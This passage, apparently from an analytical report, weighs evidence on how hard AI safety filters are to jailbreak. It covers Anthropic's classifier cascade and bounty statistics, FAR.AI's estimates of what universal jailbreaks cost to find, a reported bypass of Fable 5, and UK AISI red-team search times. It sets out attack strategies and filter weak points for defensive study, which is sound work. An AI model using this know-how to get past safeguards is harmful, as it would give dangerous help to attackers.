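Training also had to deal with labels that apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may share a harmless opening before one of them turns hazardous. If the probe had to predict the final label at every token, it would learn to score that opening at 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore gave the error at each token a weight:

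wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum runs over all the scored positions s in the exchange, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. With this setting, a token with a score of −4 has about 1/3,000 of the weight of a token with a score of 4. The probe gets almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, which suits a filter that ends the answer at its first alarm.

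Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than with a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. However, the exchanges were old, and the red-teamers had not written them to fool a probe.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. A test on old attacks can't confirm this. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on narrow data reacted largely to phrasing, so reading activations doesn't by itself keep a filter from relying on shortcuts.

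### Why it helps if two filters make different mistakes

The final system, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system adds the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose that both filters give a hazardous exchange a score of 4, that the probe passes anything scoring above −1 to the classifier, and that the system blocks exchanges with a final score above 1. (These numbers are invented.) A pattern that fools both filters equally has to lower each score by 3. A pattern that fools only one filter has to lower that filter's score by 6.7 if it is the classifier, or by 5 if it is the probe, in which case the exchange never reaches the classifier. In this example, the easiest bypass by far exploits a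 weakness common to both filters.

Such weaknesses should be rarer when the filters make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The team chose the weights using the same exchanges it tested on, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

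A simple model shows how much the correlation can matter. Suppose a random change to a prompt shifts each filter's score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, and a bypass has to lower the weighted sum by at least 4.

| Correlation between the two shifts | Chance that a random change gets one request through |
|---|---|
| 1 (the filters always move together) | 1 in 32,000 |
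| 0.9 | 1 in 49,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0 (the shifts are unrelated) | 1 in 110 million |

When shifts in the two scores are unrelated, a change that greatly lowers one score usually has little effect on the other. A universal jailbreak has to lower the sum of the scores on most requests in a domain, which is harder than lowering it on a single request.

Real attackers don't change prompts at random, and an average correlation over past attacks is weak evidence about rare inputs that both filters misclassify. The two filters also learned from similar data, and the team trained the probe in Section 5 of the paper to imitate another classifier's scores, so both filters could have learned the same shortcut from that data.

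### What the red-teamers found

For each system, participants tried to get answers to eight questions. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them. In the table, a universal attack is one that got answers to all eight.

| | First-generation design | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
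| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 4 | 1 | none in the bounty | none |
| Time to discovery | 27 hours on average for the universal ones | 100 hours for the universal one | 33 hours on average for all five | 30 hours |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost, relative to the first | 100% | 150% | 28% | 3.5% |

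The clearest improvement is that the new classifiers use less computing power. Anthropic says the production system uses roughly 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05% with the production system. Compared with the first-generation design that the team rebuilt for these tests, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the production system. The production figure also comes from a month in which the system ran silently on live traffic, while the other figures come from each system's first week in use.

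A low average refusal rate also does not carry over to models with stricter settings. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" caused Claude Fable 5's filters to switch a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic says in its documentation for Fable 5.1 that the newer model's filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless uses.

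The discovery times are hard to compare because participants reported their own hours and the table's averages cover different sets of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours, but that figure comes from a single discovery, while the minimum for the first design is the fastest of 13. Even if both systems were equally hard to break, the fastest of 13 discoveries would usually be much quicker than a single discovery. The team accepts that times and raw counts depend heavily on how much testing each system received, so it relies mainly on the rate per attempt.

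### Whether the discovery rate really fell

The production system's rate is a little over a quarter of the first design's, but it is based on only one vulnerability. If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate per attempt, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval is then about 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts for the first design and about 0.0001 to 0.028 for the production system. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a very large one.

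A direct comparison of the two systems is also inconclusive. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in total, and 22% of their attempts were on the production system. If the systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that the production system had at most one of the 14. If testing had run three times as long with the same rate of discovery, the corresponding probability would have been about 2%.

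The evidence that judging whole exchanges helps is somewhat better. The three later systems all do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. If all four systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the later ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. The data don't show that the production system improved on its two predecessors, because at the cascade's rate it would have had no more than one vulnerability nearly half the time.

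Even these calculations are too generous, because the attempts weren't independent. The production test involved 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds, so participants probably sent many of them in batches or as small variations on one another. The vulnerabilities may also be related, since Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that many of the universal jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the first design came from only six separate ideas, counting ideas instead of vulnerabilities raises the 15% in the direct comparison to 52%.

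The terms of the bounty also changed between the second and third systems:

- Participants no longer used up credits when they sent queries. Free queries encourage people to send more of them, which lowers the rate per attempt even if discoveries take just as many hours.
- The team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice. The practice material probably made the later systems easier to break.
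- The maximum reward rose to $35,000, with more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. Someone with an attack that answered six questions had less reason to submit it and more reason to keep improving it.

Some of these changes raise the rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured the size of each effect. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues consider this less important, at least between the first two systems, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

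### Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system. The invited bounty on the original prototype and the bounty on the two-stage cascade had also ended without one, so CNAS was not quite right to describe this as the first time that such testing of Anthropic's method had produced no universal jailbreaks.

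The cascade had universal jailbreaks even though the bounty found none in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found them, with substantial effort and automated tools. At the first design's rate, 569,000 attempts would have produced about three universal jailbreaks, and the chance of finding none would have been only about 4%, so the bounty results alone made the cascade look clearly stronger.

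The evidence for the production system is weaker than the evidence for the cascade. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about one universal jailbreak, with a 32% chance of producing none. The paper mentions no success by outside experts against this system, but it also doesn't state how much time they spent on it.

The footnote doesn't name the experts. The paper thanks the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FAR.AI for testing versions of the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers had previously found universal jailbreaks in the company's safeguards, one of them by using an automated system to improve a weaker attack.

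A bounty measures what its participants can do with the tools and time they are willing to use. Anthropic's bounty had attracted more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, and by February 2026 it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In its risk report, Anthropic says it knew of no universal jailbreak circulating publicly during that period. It had learned of some privately, through the bounty and outside experts, and had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic argues that when jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, fixing one may also stop others that nobody has found yet. This is plausible, but an attacker can also use a single weakness to create several universal jailbreaks until the developer finds that weakness.

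The discovery rate also covers only traffic that the classifiers screen. During testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could serve as jailbreaks. A much larger gap became public in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

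### A bypass must leave the model able to answer

A useful jailbreak has to get past the filter and still get a good answer from the model. Many jailbreaks make the request harder to understand or require the answer in an awkward form, so the model makes more mistakes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. The jailbreaks overcame the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

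Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, to measure how much capability the model lost under two of the attacks that had worked against the first-generation design. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The team was not reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that people could find others that reduced accuracy less.

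The loss of accuracy also affects which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic's February risk report assumes that a non-expert would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it prioritizes jailbreaks that are universal and leave the model's abilities largely intact. The report counts the loss of ability as a further protection, though it says its testing of this was limited.

Three months later, other researchers at Anthropic found that this protection weakens as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised requests.

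The difference would compound over a long project. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row, and jailbreaking independently reduced each answer's chance of being correct by these percentages, the chance of getting all ten would fall 56-fold with Haiku 4.5 but only 2.2-fold with Opus 4.6.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mainly test recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out on its own, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The averages may understate what an attacker would lose, because Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten ways of asking the questions for each jailbreak, and a real attacker would have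 no answer key to identify the best one.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average accuracy loss doesn't show how useful a working bypass would be. One that does get past them came from an automated search using a method developed by the UK AI Security Institute. It evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the guarded model, and reduced accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5%. Within that search, the versions that best evaded the classifier reduced the model's accuracy no more than the others did.

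Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe to release. They recommend measuring the loss of capability for each combination of model, jailbreak and task before crediting a safeguard with it.

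## FAR.AI's estimate of what a universal jailbreak costs to find

Each bounty tests one company's safeguards under its own rules, so the results are little help in judging which company's filter is harder to break. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same candidate jailbreaks against models from four companies and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July.

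### How the test worked

The candidates came from a pool of 67 building blocks. The team adapted most of these from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself. Twenty-three blocks carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it, 17 change its form and six are fixed follow-up messages. A candidate combines one block that carries the request with a valid selection of the others, which allows more than 10^8 combinations.

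Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 candidates. Software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 based on what tends to work in practice. Both sets were spread roughly evenly over the 23 request-carrying blocks, so the red-teamer couldn't keep refining one favourite. The red-teamer didn't tailor the candidates to any model or domain.

The 360 test requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical questions that are hazardous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. A candidate needs 54 successes out of 72, so it could fail half of the technical questions and still count as universal if it succeeded on all the others.

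Running every candidate on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The team avoided most of these by screening the candidates in three rounds, although the first round alone took 240,000.

### Cheap on two systems, not found on two others

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average spending per find, random search |
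|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | – |

Universal jailbreaks are therefore not always hard to find. At these rates, someone combining known techniques at random would need to try about 16 candidates on average to find one for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By comparison, an estimated 3,700 hours of effort in Anthropic's public demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak.

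For Grok 4.5, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. Neither the random search nor the expert's search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, while the expert's more often worked in three or more.

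The team also tested some older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks under either search. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology among the expert's candidates, and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so a developer can evidently eliminate these jailbreaks in one domain without reducing them in others.

### Where the services blocked requests

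Timm and colleagues also sent each request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service rejected it before the model generated an answer. This rate roughly measures how often an input filter blocked the request, and it excludes refusals written by the model. The table shows the average rate across the two kinds of request and whether the random search found a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
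|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%, found | 1%, found | 1%, none | 100%, none |
| Biological | 82%, none | 99%, none | 90%, none | 100%, none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, found | 0%, found | 11%, none | 100%, none |
| Explosives | 0%, found | 0%, found | 8%, none | 100%, none |
| Cyber | 0%, found | 0%, found | 88%, none | 100%, none |

The service blocked more than 80% of the plain requests in nine of the 20 combinations of model and domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak in any of those nine. In eight of the other eleven, it found at least one. This fits the idea that an active input filter makes broad bypasses much rarer, although companies that filter heavily may also train their models better.

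All three exceptions involve GPT-5.6 Sol, which let most chemical, radiological and explosives requests reach the model, yet the team found no universal jailbreak in those areas. Refusal training or a later check must have stopped the candidate jailbreaks. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical questions when the team sent each one ten times, compared with one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Fable 5.

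### Random against expert search

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. Expertise therefore raised the success rate per candidate about 12-fold on Grok 4.5 and about 26-fold on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The two searches nevertheless did best on largely the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by average attack success rate, once for each search. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With ten items, that means a combination's position typically differed by about one place between the two rankings. The team concludes that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found, and didn't find different ones.

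The correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion. It compares average success by domain, so it shows that both searches found, for example, one model's chemistry safeguards weak, but they could have exploited different flaws in those safeguards. Both searches also used the same 67 building blocks, which left the expert little chance to discover a new kind of weakness. And part of the correlation may reflect that Grok 4.5 is weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro overall.

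The success rates of individual building blocks are better evidence. Random candidates containing the blocks the expert favoured most succeeded more often than those without them. Several blocks that the expert avoided made no difference or reduced success. On a weak system, a beginner could therefore learn much of what the expert knew by spending a few thousand dollars on testing random combinations and keeping the blocks that helped.

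This also makes random search useful to developers, who can use it to find which subjects a filter protects badly. But it works only if some candidates succeed. There were no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so there were none to compare for common features.

### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 figures are simply total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one would spend. This attacker takes candidates in random order and tests each on eight requests. Any candidate that succeeds on at least four goes on to a longer confirmation test, and the attacker stops when one passes that too. Slightly simplified in notation, the estimate is

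cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

- c is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the length of the text and the company's prices.
- The square brackets give the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight, and the share s that passes the screen gets another 95.
- V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. V / W is therefore the average number of candidates tried before one succeeds.
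- R is a correction for near-duplicates.

As an invented example, suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, one in 20 passes both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which cost about 88 cents. Trying 20 candidates costs $17.50, and multiplying by R raises the estimate to about $26.

The confirmation test has to be long because a candidate that works 70% of the time can easily look as though it works 80% of the time in a short one. Timm and colleagues want to distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85%, wrongly accepting the lower rate at most 5% of the time and correctly accepting the higher one at least 80% of the time. The standard approximation gives

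n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80%. Distinguishing 75% from 80% would take 441 attempts, so much of the expense lies in proving that a jailbreak is reliable after finding it.

The formula applies a looser pass mark than this calculation assumes. A candidate passes with 78 successes out of 103, just over 75%, but keeping false acceptances to 5% would require about 85 successes. An attacker might accept the looser mark, since a jailbreak that works 74% of the time is nearly as useful as one that works 76%.

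The near-duplicate correction is harder to justify. The team removes the building blocks common to every candidate, then measures the similarity of two candidates as the number of blocks they share divided by the number found in either. If ten equally good jailbreaks have nothing in common, R is 1. If each pair has a similarity of one half, R is 5.5, and if all ten use the same blocks, R is 10. Timm and colleagues reason that a group of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than many dissimilar ones scattered across the search space.

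But if an attacker draws candidates at random, the average number of draws needed for a first success depends only on the share that works. If one in 20 works, the attacker needs about 20 draws, whether or not the successes resemble one another. Near-duplicates do make the measured share less certain, and a developer who fixes one may fix them all. But when used to estimate the effort of finding a first success, the correction probably makes the two weak systems look harder to break than they are.

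The table gives the formula's results for an attacker who screens candidates first and for one who runs the full 103 attempts on every candidate. It omits biology, where the random search found nothing.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
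| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening cuts the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, because most candidates fail within eight attempts. The method of counting changes the estimate about as much. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, the formula gives $206, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, which appears to be the average amount spent per jailbreak found.

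The ranking of the models by cost is more reliable than the dollar figures. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the screen from 0 to 30 requests, the median estimate across domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break at every setting.

All these estimates cover only the price of the attempts. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which include the building blocks, a set of hazardous requests, and automated graders with a list of harmful elements for each request. An attacker without them would have to spend time building substitutes. A company might also suspend an account that sent thousands of weapons questions. The team also did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful than they look.

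### The $14,200 lower bound

If no candidate succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with about 3, using a statistical rule for experiments with no successes. If a share p of all combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is 0.3%, or three in 1,000. A higher share would probably have produced at least one success.

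The team derives a lower bound of $14,200 from this, which it interprets as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. But the formula estimates an average cost, and a lucky attacker can spend much less. If the average cost is $14,200, an attacker who spends a tenth of that has about a 10% chance of success, and one who spends half has about a 39% chance.

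The $14,200 bound also doesn't seem to follow from the published formula, because it is the same for attackers who screen candidates and those who don't. When almost no candidates pass the screen, an attacker who screens makes about eight attempts per candidate, and one who doesn't makes 103. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening should be about $1,100, a thirteenth as much.

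The same $14,200 appears for every combination of model and domain without a success, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the price of an attempt differs between companies. On Grok 4.5, the random search had 63 successes at $58 each, so it cost about $3,700 across all five domains. The biology search cost at most that much and found nothing, so the same rule gives a bound of about $1,200 for biology rather than $14,200.

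FAR.AI's headline that the cost of breaking these models varies "over a hundredfold" rests on this bound, but the counts support a weaker claim. With 95% confidence, the rate of universal jailbreaks among random combinations on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 21 times lower than the rate measured on Grok 4.5, and at least six times lower than the rate measured on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because at Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, 1,000 draws would produce no universal jailbreak in only about one of every 80 million experiments.

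### How much the zeros rule out

0.3% of 10^8 combinations is 300,000. The random search on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore consistent with FAR.AI's pool containing anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks, though many of those would be near-duplicates.

The expert's 500 failures narrow the range if expertise helps as much on strong systems as on weak ones. No success in 500 attempts puts the expert's success rate below about 0.6%. On Grok 4.5, the expert's candidates were 12 times as likely to succeed as random ones. If the same ratio holds on the strong systems, fewer than about 0.05% of random combinations would work, which still allows about 50,000 working combinations. But nobody knows whether it does, because the other companies may have trained their filters to catch exactly what worked on the weak systems.

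Grading errors could also hide successes. The graders missed 23.6% of successes overall, so a candidate needs a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%, if the misses fall evenly. The miss rate was worst in biology, at a third. A biology jailbreak that always worked would score 67% on average and would reach 75% (54 out of 72) only about 8% of the time. Grading errors may therefore partly explain the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both services also blocked most biology requests.

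But the misses can't be spread quite evenly. The graders missed 27% of true successes on explosives, so if the misses were even, a perfect jailbreak would score 73% on average, yet the team found several that reached 75%. The true miss rate may also be somewhat higher than reported, because reviewers rechecked only the 84 answers on which the graders and the human labels disagreed. This recheck could correct human mistakes that had counted against the graders, but not mistakes that the humans and graders shared. It lowered the measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%.

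Grading errors are a less likely explanation for the zeros on the two strong systems. The hand-labelled sample included 200 randomly chosen answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Labellers initially counted five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the graders had missed, but rejected all five on a second look. If the newer models behave similarly, there were few successes for the graders to miss.

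In the opening round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning, while the other two models ran at their highest. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so the two strong systems were at a slight disadvantage, which makes their zeros slightly more convincing.

A much larger gap comes from leaving out adaptive methods, which repeatedly change an attack in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues fixed every candidate in advance, so no attempt could build on the result of an earlier one. They excluded adaptive methods because running them for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving.

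Two earlier results suggest how much the kind of search that FAR.AI omitted could matter, though neither concerns Fable 5. In Xin and colleagues' test, using a weak filter's verdicts roughly tripled one technique's success rate. About a month before Fable 5 came out, Zhu and colleagues reported an automated search that got past Anthropic's classifiers on most prompts.

FAR.AI doesn't present the zeros as proof of security. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. To meet what the study calls a minimal standard, a model must resist known techniques that other companies already defend against. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly failed. For the other two models, the result shows that random combinations of these techniques don't often work, but it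 gives little idea of how much a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would need to spend.

The results may also go out of date, because companies can change their filters at any time. The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

### Whether a bypass caused Fable 5's suspension

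Even a narrow jailbreak can have serious consequences for a developer. A month before FAR.AI tested Fable 5, Anthropic took the model offline because of the Commerce Department's order. Accounts differ on how much a reported jailbreak contributed.

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the order, a letter of 12 June from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says the letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' report in the same paper, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes a stated risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That risk explains why the government used export controls, but not why it acted three days after the release.

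The link to a jailbreak first came from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter contained no specific details, but that it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), gives a similar account from government officials, who said that a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon.

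Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* for Fox Business, reported that a senior official attributed the controls to Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. The accounts could both be true if the jailbreak started the dispute and the company's response made it worse. The public evidence supports the view that the reported bypass prompted the order, but not that it was the only reason.

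They disagree more directly about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave an attacker little that wasn't already available, which contradicts the claim about Mythos-level capabilities. The government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge which account is right.

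Anthropic trained a new classifier before restoring access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its result of zero for cyber requests applies to the strengthened safeguards and may not apply to those that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

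## The UK AI Security Institute's tests and the time they took

A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does the adaptive testing that FAR.AI left out. Developers give the team access to their systems, and its members pose as attackers and report what they find.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of its testing. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. It had studied more than 30 models by then, but the report doesn't give the number whose safeguards were tested.

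In the report, a universal jailbreak is one that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. AISI's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, refers to a range of request categories, which is a stricter standard. The first definition fits AISI's main example better because that example covers a single category, biological misuse. AISI says its jailbreaks reliably obtained information nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

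### Ten minutes and seven hours

To show that some safeguards had improved, AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to find a new universal jailbreak. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

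Both tests were about biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks performed about equally well. AISI measured performance by how often the model complied, and it cautions that this doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both systems or whether the same person attacked both.

The ratio depends partly on what other people had published. Without the public vulnerability, the first search might also have taken hours. If someone published a jailbreak for the second system and the developer had not yet fixed it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

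Each time also comes from a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If a tester has a constant chance of success per hour, searches of ten minutes and seven hours give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the true ratio of average search times. The evidence would be weaker still if AISI had picked the pair because the contrast was large. Under the same assumption, the slowest search among 30 equally hard systems would typically take more than 100 times as long as the fastest. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because a known attack was enough for one system and the other required a new one.

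### What expert hours leave out

Davies, whose team runs these tests, calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. One problem is that the time depends on the attacker's skill. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants of varied skill needed thousands of hours to produce one clear universal jailbreak. Nobody knows how much of the difference between the two tests comes from the participants and how much from the systems.

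The seven hours don't include the two years the team had already spent learning how to attack such systems. OpenAI makes a similar point about the private companies that test its safeguards, which carry techniques over from one model to the next. Attacking the latest model can therefore take much less time than learning how to do it.

Testers' growing experience also makes it harder to compare tests over time. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the testers had become twice as fast during the six months between the two systems, the second search would have taken 14 hours at their earlier speed, and the increase would have been about 80-fold. Search times could therefore stay the same for years even if the safeguards improved greatly.

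AISI found a jailbreak in every system partly because its testers kept trying. If they had stopped after five hours on each system, AISI would have reported a universal jailbreak for the first system and none for the second. The result also depends on the required standard, which AISI describes for this comparison only as a high rate of compliance, without giving a percentage. Such results would be easier to interpret if testers published the number of attempts as well as the hours, as Anthropic did for its second-generation classifiers.

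### Differences between domains, developers and kinds of access

Other comparisons from AISI's testing show that the improvement has been uneven. The times come from Davies's December 2025 talk and AISI's report, and the 15-fold figure for open weights comes from the summary published with the talk.

| Comparison | Quicker search | Slower search | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
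| The same model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open-weight against closed models | not given | not given | 15 |

The difference between domains helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks seem to conflict. On the day of a release, a developer can accurately report strong safeguards based on tests with biology questions, while users post harmful answers from the same model on other subjects. Even within one domain, AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

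Anyone can download an open-weight model. Users can then cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. AISI sees early evidence that leaving hazardous material out of the training data could help, but considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

### Investment and general capability

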